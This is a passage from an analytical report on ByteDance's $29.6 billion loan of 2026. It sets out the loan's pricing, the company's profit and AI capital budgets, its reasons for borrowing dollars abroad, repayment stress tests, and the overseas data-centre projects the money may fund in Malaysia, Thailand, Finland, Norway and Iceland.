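A company that takes out a project loan to build one data centre usually receives the money in stages as construction progresses, and the banks expect the data centre's own income to repay them. If the project stalls, they can stop lending. ByteDance's banks have less control over the spending, but they depend less on the success of any one project, because the borrower owes them the money whatever happens to the data centres.

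The stated purpose is therefore consistent with the Reuters report that the money is mainly for AI, but doesn't confirm it. Even if Reuters' sources described ByteDance's plans correctly in September, the company could later change them without breaking a promise to the banks. Unless the contract forbids it, ByteDance could also use the loan to repay its 2024 debt, although the reports in June described the whole amount as new money.

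### Whether a low margin shows low risk

The Next Web argues that the 68 basis points reflect ByteDance's strength as a business that generates cash. This is partly right, since banks would not lend so much without collateral at this price if they thought a default likely. By a rough calculation, if a bank expects to lose 60% of its money in a default, a margin of 0.68% a year covers its expected losses only if the yearly chance of default is below about 1.1%. At 85 basis points, the limit is about 1.4%.

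The banks' own estimates were probably well below 1.1%, because the margin must also cover their staff and capital costs. But a bank may accept a thin margin for other reasons, such as fees, the hope of selling the borrower other services, or a lack of better places to lend. The margin alone therefore does not show how confident the banks were in the borrower.

In 2019, ByteDance paid 280 basis points over Libor, which was usually higher than SOFR because it included the risk of lending to banks. With the standard adjustment of about 26 basis points for the three-month rate, that margin was equivalent to about 306 over SOFR. It fell to 85 in 2024. A drop that large very likely reflects a real change in how banks judged the company, which had grown enormously in the meantime.

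The margin fell from 85 to 68 basis points even though ByteDance borrowed nearly three times as much. A larger loan would normally cost more, because the borrower has more debt to repay and must attract more money from each bank. The length of the loan doesn't explain the drop, since both loans run for three years and can be extended to five. Either the banks thought ByteDance had become safer despite the extra debt, or they were more eager to lend.

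The size of the lenders' orders, in a year with few other large loans, suggests that they were eager to lend. Deals were scarce in 2024 too, so lenders were already competing then, but competition may have grown stronger. The margin fell by only 17 basis points, which competition alone could explain. The lower margin is therefore weak evidence that ByteDance became a safer borrower between 2024 and 2026, though it may have.

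Reports of the loan mention neither a credit rating nor the price of a traded ByteDance bond, either of which would be a useful check. The margin is also a poor guide to how the risk changes after signing, because it stays the same unless the contract provides for an increase. If ByteDance's finances weakened in 2027, it could still be paying a margin of 68 basis points, whereas a bond's price would fall as investors lost confidence in the company.

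## Why a profitable company borrows, and what it can repay from

ByteDance earned about $20 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take about nine months to earn the $29.6 billion it borrowed. Whether it needed the loan depends on how much it plans to spend on AI and how much of its profit it can use outside China. Its reported budgets for 2026 range from about $24 billion to $70 billion, and its profit would cover the lowest but not the highest.

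### The capital budget for 2026

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure for 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). That was about 7% more than the roughly 150 billion yuan it spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. ByteDance budgeted about 85 billion yuan of the 2026 total for AI processors, and might spend more on them if it could buy Nvidia's better chips.

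By May, ByteDance had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. Feng's two sources called the earlier figure of 160 billion yuan preliminary. One of them attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips, so some of the extra money would cover higher prices rather than more computing. The May plan happens to be about the same size as the loan.

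Eighteen days later, on 27 May, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion for the year, or about 470 billion yuan at the exchange rate of September 2026. Feng's sources, by contrast, described a budget that the company had already raised. In August ByteDance was still only considering $70 billion, according to 鞭牛士Bianews. It had also discussed $100 billion for 2027 if the economy and the business environment stayed healthy.

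The Bloomberg and Financial Times figures may not measure the same thing. Bloomberg's sources described $70 billion as more than double the 2025 total, but it is more than three times the Financial Times figure for 2025, 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion). Bloomberg's sources may have counted all of ByteDance's capital expenditure, including offices and ordinary servers, while the Financial Times figure covered only AI infrastructure. If so, the gap between the budgets is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

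Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI* cites Bloomberg but spreads the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027, which is probably a mistake. Bloomberg's article gives the figure for "this year", and the separate $100 billion for 2027 makes a two-year total unlikely, although the resulting average of $35 billion a year would fit Feng's report.

No outlet appears to have reported a final budget for 2026 by early December. There are signs of heavy spending since the loan. As of October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered Nvidia graphics cards with a list price of more than $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). ByteDance's share of the order is unknown, and it may not have paid for it yet. The May plan of more than 200 billion yuan is the best-supported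 figure for 2026. ByteDance would have struggled to spend $70 billion by December on a budget it was still debating in August.

### How much ByteDance earned in 2025

Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance earned roughly $50 billion in 2025. A month earlier, Chinese media had reported that its net profit for the same year fell by more than 70%. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* attributed the figure to the newspaper Securities Times and the fall to heavy AI spending in the third and fourth quarters. In China Daily, Li (2026), *ByteDance's overseas revenue surges, but profits hit by AI spending*, also blamed AI spending, listing purchases of computing power, model development and infrastructure.

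Li Liang, a vice president at Douyin, disputed the explanation but not the figure. He said the fall came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs, which did not reflect the company's operations, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026). Excluding those changes, he said, revenue and profit had both grown. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported him as saying that the 70% figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards, the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use. He conceded that the operating margin had slipped in the second half of the year because Douyin's shopping business was growing more slowly and ByteDance was investing more in new businesses.

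Preferred shares usually give investors rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to sell their shares back to the company. If the company might have to buy them back, it may record them as a debt in its accounts and revalue them every year. When the company becomes more valuable, this debt grows, and the company records the increase as a loss.

Suppose a company earns $10 million from its business in each of two years. In the first year, the value of its preferred shares stays at $20 million, and it reports a profit of $10 million. In the second year, their value rises to $27 million. The company deducts the $7 million increase and reports a profit of $3 million, a fall of 70%, although the increase required no payment and the business earned as much cash as before.

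ByteDance appears to have shares of this kind. In November 2026 it proposed a new deadline for going public or letting outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). A right to sell back shares could easily lead to the accounting Li Liang described, though the terms of ByteDance's preferred shares are not public.

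An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price set in advance. The company records the option's value as a staff cost without paying cash. It does pay cash if it later buys back the options or shares, which ByteDance does regularly.

A rough estimate shows how large these items must have been. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $120 billion, up about 30% from a year earlier. Revenue was therefore about $92 billion in the first half of 2025, which suggests at least $185 billion for the whole year. Sales grew by nearly 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad in 2025, or about 27% overall, so 2024 revenue was perhaps $145 billion. 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, an opinion article on a Chinese technology site, puts the 2024 net margin at 21%. That implies a 2024 profit of about $30 billion, and a 70% fall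 would have left about $9 billion in 2025.

Preferred shares and options could have accounted for the roughly $41 billion difference between $50 billion and $9 billion. If preferred shares made up 40% of ByteDance, for example, a $100 billion rise in the company's value would have added $40 billion to the debt in its accounts. Share prices did rise steeply that year. In November 2025, bidding for Bank of China's block of shares lifted ByteDance's implied value from $360 billion to $480 billion.

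AI spending is a much weaker explanation. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, so it was between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. If ByteDance made only $9 billion in all of 2025 on the same measure, it lost at least $11 billion in the second half. It would then have made $20 billion in the next six months while raising its AI budget, and its spending plans cannot explain that recovery.

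Li Liang had an interest in defending his employer, but the later figures mostly support him. They fit less well with the full $50 billion, because ByteDance would have had to earn at least $28 billion in the second half of 2025, well above the first half, at a time when he said margins were slipping. The autumn shopping season may explain some of the increase, or Bloomberg's sources may have used a broader measure of profit, such as profit before tax. A reasonable estimate of annual profit is $40 billion to $50 billion, and the lower end matches the pace of 2026.

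### Earnings, spending and the loan

The table assumes a profit of $40 billion a year. It shows how much money is left after each budget without the loan, if ByteDance spends the whole loan that year, and if it spends a third of it. A minus sign marks a shortfall. With a profit of $50 billion, every result would be $10 billion higher.

| Budget for one year | Spending | Without the loan | With the whole loan | With a third of the loan |
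|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary plan for 2026, 160 billion yuan | $24 billion | $16 billion | $46 billion | $26 billion |
| May plan for 2026, 200 billion yuan | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Top figure discussed for 2026 | $70 billion | −$30 billion | About zero | −$20 billion |
| Figure discussed for 2027 | $100 billion | −$60 billion | −$30 billion | −$50 billion |

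ByteDance could pay for either of the first two budgets from profit. It could not do so at $70 billion, and the loan would almost exactly fill the gap for one year. The $20 billion that ByteDance first asked for in June equals the difference between that budget and the $50 billion profit Bloomberg had reported in May, though this may be a coincidence. If ByteDance spent $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, it would be $70 billion to $90 billion short over the two years, and the loan would cover less than half of that.

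Profit is only a rough guide to the cash a company can spend. When ByteDance buys a server, it pays at once but deducts the cost from profit over the years it expects to use the machine, which is called depreciation. If it spent $30 billion on servers and deducted the cost evenly over five years, its cash would fall by $30 billion in the first year and its profit by $6 billion. Its profit would fall by another $6 billion in each of the next four years, although it would spend no more cash to buy those servers.

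A company with many existing servers therefore generates more cash from its operations than it reports in profit, while a company that is buying servers quickly can run short of cash even when its profits look healthy. 钛媒体 infers from ByteDance's half-year profit of $20 billion that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, is very healthy. That inference isn't justified unless we also know how much ByteDance spent on capital projects in those six months.

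Bloomberg's sources expected ByteDance's 2025 profit to pay for much of its 2026 spending. But ByteDance had already spent about $22 billion of that profit on AI infrastructure in 2025. That would leave about $28 billion, before share buybacks and debt repayments and before adding back depreciation. With another $40 billion from 2026, ByteDance would have about $68 billion, nearly enough for the largest budget. It would also have had savings from earlier years, but their size is unknown.

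The Next Web makes the stronger claim that ByteDance could not afford either of two projects from operating cash flow alone. One is a model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model), and the other is the larger data-centre cluster in Inner Mongolia. The article gives no cost for either. If both fall within the May plan, ByteDance could pay for them out of one year's profit. The claim holds only for a budget near $70 billion, and even then it leaves out savings. The claim is compatible with Bloomberg's report that profit pays for much of the spending but not all.

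ByteDance's actions after arranging the loan also suggest that it was not short of cash. In November it offered to buy back up to $6 billion of its own shares, at a price 20% higher than a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. A company that urgently needed money for data centres would have had good reason to delay the buyback. ByteDance also expected to receive more than $6 billion, enough to pay for the buyback, from selling its games business, Moonton, to the Saudi company Savvy Games Group.

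### Reasons to borrow dollars abroad

A profitable company can still lack money in the country where it needs it. ByteDance's overseas share of revenue rose from about 25% in 2024 to a little over 30% in 2025. (Contrary Research's estimate for 2024 was about 30%, which would make the 2025 share about 35%.) Nobody has reported how much of its profit comes from abroad. If the overseas share of profit matches that of revenue, ByteDance earns $12 billion to $15 billion a year outside China and would need two years or more to save $29.6 billion there. The true profit may be lower, because much of the overseas growth comes from TikTok Shop, and young shopping businesses often spend heavily to win customers.

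Chinese rules make it harder to fill the gap with money held in China. A company that wants to change yuan into dollars for an investment abroad normally has to file the project with the authorities, who can delay or block it. A Chinese subsidiary can send profit to a foreign parent as dividends, but these usually carry a withholding tax of up to 10%. For the parent to receive $29.6 billion, the Chinese business might have to pay out $32.9 billion, including $3.3 billion in tax. If ByteDance later repaid the banks from Chinese profits, borrowing would only postpone that tax. Nobody involved in the loan has given these rules as a reason for it, so their importance here is an inference.

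One of Reuters' sources said the money is for projects outside China. If that is right, where ByteDance holds its cash explains the loan better than an overall shortage of cash does. Spending abroad would also explain why ByteDance would borrow in dollars. Builders and chip suppliers abroad mostly want dollars, and if ByteDance already holds them, it does not have to worry about the yuan falling before it pays its bills.

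ByteDance could have raised the dollars by selling new shares instead. At a valuation of $400 billion, selling $29.6 billion of new shares would have given the buyers about 6.9% of the company. Their share of a $40 billion annual profit would be about $2.8 billion, roughly twice the loan's annual interest, and they would be entitled to their share of profits for as long as they held the stock. Borrowing avoids diluting existing shareholders, but the company has to repay the loan.

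At a higher valuation, a company gives up less ownership to raise the same amount. If ByteDance had raised the $29.6 billion by selling new shares at a $600 billion valuation, the buyers would have received 4.7% of the company. 网易's *字节跳动将以4,000亿美元的估值回购股票* (2026) reports that ByteDance bought back employees' options in April at a valuation above $600 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the memo that later raised the value of some staff shares by only 5%, to a price that implies a $400 billion valuation. 网易 may have confused the employee buyback with a private sale between investors.

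Expectations about the share price also favour debt. ByteDance's board concluded in May that a listing was unlikely soon because the company's value would keep rising, according to 钛媒体. Directors who believe that would not want to sell a large block of shares now. 钛媒体 also argues that ByteDance is using cheap debt to give shareholders a way to sell, while it keeps its own cash for AI. There is no evidence that the loan pays for the buyback directly, but borrowing for data centres frees the same amount of ByteDance's own cash for other purposes.

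Finally, the loan was cheap and available. Banks were competing to lend in a year with few large deals, and ByteDance could not count on the same terms in 2027. A careful finance department might well have borrowed on these terms before it knew whether the budget would be $30 billion or $70 billion, and ByteDance was still weighing its budget when the banks placed their orders. This explanation is also an inference, but it doesn't assume that ByteDance was running out of money.

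### If profit falls

Suppose ByteDance spends the whole loan at once, on top of its yearly capital budget, and then saves part of its profit to repay the banks. The most it can spend on capital projects each year without more borrowing is:

yearly limit = profit − interest − (loan ÷ years)

Interest is about $1.4 billion a year at the early December rate. Saving to repay the loan takes another $9.9 billion a year over three years, or $5.9 billion a year over five. The table applies the formula to a profit of $40 billion and to three lower profits.

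| Yearly profit | Limit if the loan runs three years | Limit if it runs five years |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $28.7 billion | $32.7 billion |
| $30 billion (down 25%) | $18.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| $20 billion (down 50%) | $8.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| $12 billion (down 70%) | $0.7 billion | $4.7 billion |

At its present profit, ByteDance could repay the loan in three years and still spend slightly less than the May plan on capital projects each year. With an extension to five years, it could afford the full plan. If profit fell by a quarter, it would have to cut spending below the 2025 level of about $22 billion to repay in three years. If profit halved, it would have to stop most of its building or take out a new loan. A budget of $70 billion a year far exceeds every limit in the table, so ByteDance would rely on lenders to refinance the debt.

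The test is too strict in one way, because it subtracts capital expenditure from a profit already reduced by depreciation on earlier spending. If depreciation were $10 billion a year, every limit would rise by $10 billion. But the test is too lenient in other ways, because it leaves out share buybacks and whatever remains of the $10.8 billion loan from 2024.

The cause of a fall in profit would matter as much as its size. If profit fell because AI was costing too much, ByteDance could save cash by ordering fewer chips and delaying new data centres, though it would still have to honour existing contracts. A slump in Chinese advertising would be worse, because it would hit the business that is supposed to pay for everything else. Zhang Yiming reportedly expects ByteDance to catch up with the leading AI companies in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, so the loan may fall due before the AI business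 earns enough to repay much of it.

Shareholders could also make a large claim on the same cash. The Business Times reports that ByteDance wants to move its deadline for going public, or letting outside investors sell back their stakes, by four years to 11 December 2030, which implies that the present deadline is in December 2026. It is unclear whether shareholders have agreed. If investors holding 10% of the company sold back their shares at the November price, ByteDance would owe them $40 billion, more than the entire loan. The new deadline would fall between the loan's first due date in 2029 and its extended one in 2031. If the loan is extended, ByteDance could therefore have to pay shareholders before it has repaid the banks, unless the loan contract prevents it.

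ByteDance would also have to repay the loan in dollars. If its overseas profit is about $12 billion a year, saving for the repayment and paying the interest would take $11.3 billion a year, leaving about $0.7 billion for new projects abroad. If it used money from China instead, it would face the same rules and taxes that made borrowing attractive. If the dollar rose by 10% against the yuan from its September level, the repayment would cost about 219 billion yuan instead of 199 billion.

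## The data centres outside China that the money pays for

ByteDance gets computing power abroad by investing in data centres for TikTok and by renting capacity from other companies. The Reuters source who said that the loan would fund projects outside China also described ByteDance as the offtaker for many of the data centres being built in Southeast Asia. Wu and Ngui explain that an offtaker signs a binding contract to buy a set amount of a data centre's capacity.

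No outlet has tied the loan to a named site outside China. The Next Web linked it to one location, Inner Mongolia, which is in China. The Reuters source said that ByteDance had agreed to buy capacity in many of the Southeast Asian data centres, but did not explicitly say that the loan would pay for them. ByteDance's known projects abroad are therefore only possible uses of the loan.

A data centre tenant normally starts paying when the capacity is ready, years after the builder first needs money. If ByteDance only rented, it would have little use for $29.6 billion at the start. A loan this large makes more sense if ByteDance also plans to buy its own servers, pay some rent in advance or keep several years of rent in reserve.

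### From a plot of land to a ByteDance contract

A rented AI data centre usually involves at least three companies. A developer acquires the land, arranges the power supply and puts up the building. An operator installs the chips and keeps them running. A customer such as ByteDance pays the operator for computing, and the operator uses part of that income to pay rent to the developer. ByteDance can also rent space directly from a developer and install its own servers.

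A project in the Philippines shows how companies divide the work of building and running a data centre. YCO Cloud (2026), a developer, announced in September that it would supply the site and that Aolani, an operator founded in Singapore, would finance, install and run the chips. A local industrial-park company is providing the land, power and water. The partners plan to start with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2027. ByteDance reportedly works with Aolani in Malaysia, but is not known to be a customer of the Philippine project.

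The customer often signs before the chips arrive, because the contract helps the other companies borrow. Suppose an operator needs $100 million for chips and wants to borrow $80 million of it at 8% over five years. The repayments would be about $20 million a year. If ByteDance agrees to pay $35 million a year and running costs are $8 million, the operator has $27 million a year to cover the repayments. Without the contract, the lender would have to trust the operator to find customers who would pay enough.

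Lenders rely on such contracts. Nscale, a British operator that rents chips to ByteDance, sought loans in 2025 backed by its data-centre leases and the chips it planned to buy, according to The Edge Singapore. Lenders separately agreed to lend $1.4 billion for chips linked to contracts that Nscale's European customers had signed. Nscale can draw that money as it installs the hardware, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*.

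Developers borrow for the buildings in a similar way. Zdata, a Chinese developer whose clients include ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, was looking to borrow about $500 million in September 2025 to build in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reported that Zdata's Malaysian unit had bought 38 acres there the year before. It is unclear whether ByteDance has agreed to take any of the Johor capacity.

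The Reuters source who described ByteDance as an offtaker also said that the banks in the $29.6 billion loan were "counting purely on ByteDance's name". Lenders to ByteDance's suppliers also rely partly on its credit standing, so trouble at ByteDance could hurt banks that had never lent to it directly.

### Owning against renting

| | ByteDance owns the data centre | ByteDance rents from an operator |
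|---|---|---|
| Who pays up front | ByteDance | The developer and the operator, largely with borrowed money |
| Who owns the chips | ByteDance | The operator |
| Who pays for unused capacity | ByteDance | Usually ByteDance until the contract ends, then the operator |
| Who loses if old chips are worth little | ByteDance | Mostly the operator |

Renting spreads the cost over time but usually raises it. Suppose a set of chips costs $2.5 billion and is worth nothing after five years. An operator that wanted a 10% yearly return would have to charge about $660 million a year for the hardware alone. If ByteDance bought the chips with its loan, at the early December rate of 4.7%, it could pay them off over the same five years for about $573 million a year. Owning would save it nearly $90 million a year, not counting electricity, staff and the building.

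ByteDance may still prefer to rent because US export rules limit the chips it can buy for itself, and an operator may already have a building with power. A conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, while prefabricated units can arrive within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. A conventional building started when ByteDance arranged the loan would open between autumn 2028 and autumn 2029, when the loan first falls due.

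Renting also limits the damage if ByteDance misjudges how much computing it needs, but only when the contract is short. Operators with large debts want customers to commit for years and to pay whether or not they use the chips. If ByteDance signed for 100 megawatts (MW) on those terms and used 60, it would still pay for all 100.

Such a contract is much like a debt. If ByteDance promised to pay $500 million a year for five years, those payments would be worth about $2.2 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. Under international accounting rules, a company that controls particular leased equipment for more than a year must usually record a liability of about that size. It may not have to if it buys computing as a service and the operator decides which machines to use. Either way, ByteDance would owe the money, so its bank loans are only part of what it has committed to pay.

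One difference from a loan favours ByteDance: it would not normally owe rent on a data centre that never opened.

### Aolani's chips in Malaysia

ByteDance's largest reported rental by number of chips is in Malaysia. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani to install about 500 Nvidia systems there, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Newswav's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips to do AI research outside China and meet demand from customers worldwide.

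Each system is a rack of 72 chips that work closely together. Aolani was to acquire the racks from Aivres, which assembles servers with Nvidia chips, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. That is about $5 million a rack, or $69,000 a chip. The price per chip includes a share of the rack's other processors and networking, but apparently not the building or its power supply.

Aolani would buy and own the racks. ByteDance would use them through Aolani's cloud service, and Nvidia said it had no objection to this arrangement, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). ByteDance would therefore not have to pay the $2.5 billion upfront, although its rent would eventually have to cover most of the cost.

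At the time of the order, Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware. Few lenders would have financed a 25-fold expansion on Aolani's record alone, so a long contract with ByteDance was probably essential. The terms of that contract and of Aolani's borrowing are not public.

It is also unclear how much of the cluster exists. In September, Aolani (2026) announced that it would install another 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. That implies about 26,000 before the addition, 10,000 fewer than ByteDance's cluster was supposed to contain. The cluster may have been unfinished or smaller than planned. Some of the new chips could also be meant for ByteDance, but they are Blackwell Ultras, a newer type than the B200.

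The Philippine site apparently accounts for more than 10,000 of the 22,000, which would leave Aolani with about 38,000 chips in Malaysia. ByteDance's cluster would take up nearly all of them if Aolani completed it as reported, so Aolani would depend heavily on ByteDance as a customer.

Aolani's new agreement with Nvidia includes revenue sharing and "credit support", which usually means that a stronger company promises to cover some of a weaker one's obligations. Nvidia's backing may therefore help Aolani finance the new chips, as ByteDance's contract presumably did for the earlier ones.

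In October, Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, to open from the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). It had committed to about 80 MW there in 2026. Its September figures imply roughly 2.1 kilowatts a chip, so 500 MW could power about 240,000 chips. Those chips would cost nearly $17 billion at the price reported in March.

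A letter of intent is usually not binding, and Aolani would need customers with very large budgets to carry out the plan. Aolani says the capacity will serve "global hyperscalers and AI-native companies". ByteDance could fit that description, but so could many American companies, and Aolani has not publicly linked ByteDance to the expansion.

### TikTok's sites in Thailand, Finland and Brazil

Thailand is the only known location with a project nearly as large as the loan. In 2026, the Thai authorities approved a TikTok project to add servers in the country, with a total investment of 842 billion baht (about $24.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). That is about 84% of the loan.

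The Thai project also fits the Reuters account better than a pure rental does, because it is outside China and buying servers requires large payments early on. But an investment approval usually gives a company permits or tax benefits for a plan. It doesn't show that the company has spent the money or will spend the full amount.

Whether ByteDance needs the loan also depends on how fast it spends. Over five years, $24.8 billion would be about $5 billion a year, which ByteDance could probably pay from its overseas profit of perhaps $12 billion to $15 billion a year. It would be more likely to need the loan if it wanted to install most of the servers by 2028.

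It is also unclear how many of the servers are for AI. TikTok needs ordinary servers to store and deliver videos, and AI chips to recommend videos and run newer AI products. At Aolani's price, $24.8 billion would buy about 357,000 AI chips, but the real number must be far lower if the investment includes buildings and ordinary servers.

The Finnish project is much smaller. Capacity's *ByteDance signals major AI infrastructure push with $23bn investment plan* (2025) links to another story in the trade publication about TikTok investing €1 billion in a data centre in Finland. TikTok has presented its European data centres mainly as a way to keep European users' data in Europe, so the project is weaker evidence of spending on AI, though it is still spending outside China.

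TikTok has also announced a data centre in Ceará, a state in north-eastern Brazil. Its only known link to the loan is that it is outside China, and it is unclear how much ByteDance itself would pay for it. A US rule of November 2026 singles out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for controls on advanced chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). ByteDance reportedly has projects in at least three of these countries.

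### Nscale's chips in Norway and Iceland

Nscale has agreed leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese companies including ByteDance and Tencent, a figure that AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes to unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times. The deals are at different stages. ByteDance's are for capacity in Norway and Iceland, and Tencent's is for about 6,000 chips in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026).

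ByteDance's part of the $3 billion is unknown. Tencent's chips are a newer model than the B200, but at $69,000 each they would cost about $420 million. Even with several years of electricity and a profit for Nscale, Tencent's lease is probably worth well under half of the total. ByteDance could account for much of the rest, though other Chinese customers also have a share.

The evidence is firmer for one site, at Glomfjord in Norway. Nscale's filings for a planned share listing in New York include a $105 million loan agreement, first signed in June 2025, that finances 2,304 B200 chips there. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) explains that the agreement lists a cloud contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. The filings do not mention ByteDance, but the Financial Times identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary.

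The $105 million loan comes to about $45,600 a chip. If the Norwegian hardware cost as much per chip as Aolani's, the loan would cover about two-thirds of the cost, and Nscale would have to find the rest elsewhere. Nscale owes the lenders for chips that ByteDance gets to use. This is the best-documented example of a ByteDance contract supporting another company's debt.

The lenders are also exposed if ByteDance has to leave. The Australian bank Macquarie has provided $332 million of loans linked to ByteDance's use of the Norwegian and Icelandic sites, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026). If export controls end the arrangement, the bank can demand early repayment. Faisal (2026) reported in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* that Nscale now needs a US licence to keep serving ByteDance at both sites. Nscale says it has enough cash to keep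 operating and could find other customers if necessary.

At the Glomfjord rate, the full $332 million would finance about 7,300 chips, a fifth of the number planned for Malaysia. ByteDance's payments have also been small compared with its own loan. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Spring paid Nscale about $24 million in 2025, which was 73% of Nscale's revenue. That is less than 0.1% of the $29.6 billion loan.

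ByteDance's payments to Nscale may have grown in 2026. Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its revenue, or about $73 million, in the first half of the year. If that customer was still ByteDance, it paid three times as much in those six months as in all of 2025. But Nscale did not name the customer, and it also has large contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic.

An earlier Nscale proposal gives reason for caution about the $3 billion. In 2025 the company tried to raise debt on the basis of a possible $2 billion contract to give ByteDance access to 27,000 GB200 chips in Norway. ByteDance confirmed that the companies had held talks but said the figure "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation", according to Data Center Dynamics. The 2,304 chips at Glomfjord are less than a tenth of the number proposed. An operator that wants to borrow has good reason to emphasise its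 biggest prospective contracts, so a figure that includes unfinished deals may never become revenue.

Nscale's borrowing no longer depends mainly on ByteDance. Its total debt had reached $5.5 billion by November, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt and a bigger bet* (Dina, 2026), and the Macquarie loans make up about 6% of that.

### The projects beside the loan

| Project | Reported value | What the value covers | Compared with the loan | Status |
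|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aolani, Malaysia | More than $2.5 billion | Hardware that Aolani buys | About 8% | Planned in March 2026, completion unconfirmed |
| TikTok, Thailand | $24.8 billion | Total planned investment | About 84% | Approved in 2026 |
| TikTok, Finland | €1 billion | TikTok's investment | About 4% | Reported by December 2025 |
| Nscale, Norway and Iceland | Part of $3 billion | Leases with several Chinese companies | At most 10% | Chips in use in Norway, other deals at different stages |

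The four values add up to a little over $31 billion, and their closeness to the size of the loan is almost certainly a coincidence. The Malaysian figure is Aolani's spending, the Nscale figure includes other companies' rent, and ByteDance may spread its Thai investment over many years. If the loan pays only for what ByteDance would own, only the Thai and Finnish projects count. They total about $26 billion, nearly all of which depends on one Thai approval.

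At $69,000 a chip, the $29.6 billion loan could buy at most about 426,000 chips, nearly 12 times as many as in the reported Malaysian cluster. At Aolani's rate of power use, they would need about 890 MW. Aolani's whole plan for Malaysia, including the letters of intent, is 580 MW. ByteDance would get fewer chips in practice, because it would also have to pay for buildings, power equipment and electricity.

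### ByteDance's part in Southeast Asia's building boom

There is no public figure for ByteDance's share of the data centres under construction in Southeast Asia. The Reuters source said "many", which could mean a large part of the region's new capacity or small contracts at a lot of sites.

According to Yicai Global, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, expects sales of computing services in Southeast Asia to exceed $10 billion in 2026. TikTok's Thai project alone would cost more than twice that, although one year's sales are not directly comparable with an investment that lasts for years. The property company Cushman & Wakefield estimated in 2025 that data centres across Asia would grow by about 32% a year through 2028, compared with 18% in the United States. At 32% a year, the Asian sector would more than double in three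 years.

ByteDance faces strong competition for sites. Global hyperscalers have invested more than $50 billion in data centres and cloud services in Southeast Asia, according to Aolani's announcement. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, Digitimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are driving the next increase in Malaysia's AI capacity. Developers are borrowing heavily to keep up. DayOne, a Singapore-based company expanding in Malaysia, sought to double one of its loans to as much as $7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Data Center Firm DayOne Seeks to Boost Loan to Record $7 Billion* (2026).

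Land and power are likely to affect how quickly Malaysia can add sites of several hundred megawatts. Limits on either could delay Aolani's 500 MW plan, which the company intends to split among several locations. Data centres are already straining local resources in Malaysia, according to *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026). There are no reports that a shortage of power or water has delayed a ByteDance project.

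Demand is a more immediate concern for the region's lenders. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre specialist, told Yicai that Chinese internet companies had built data centres in Southeast Asia to serve the region's growing e-commerce business and to get around the US ban on advanced chips. An unnamed person in the AI chip industry said that if the companies could no longer use the data centres to serve China, local customers could not use all the computing capacity. Operators would then have to find new customers or cut their prices.

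Some lenders have already become more careful. A company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients recently asked to extend its loans, and the lenders delayed a decision, saying they needed to make further checks. Yicai did not name the company or say whether ByteDance was one of its clients. But a developer whose lenders relied on a ByteDance contract could face the same checks when its loans fall due.

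## Which chips American and Chinese rules let the money buy

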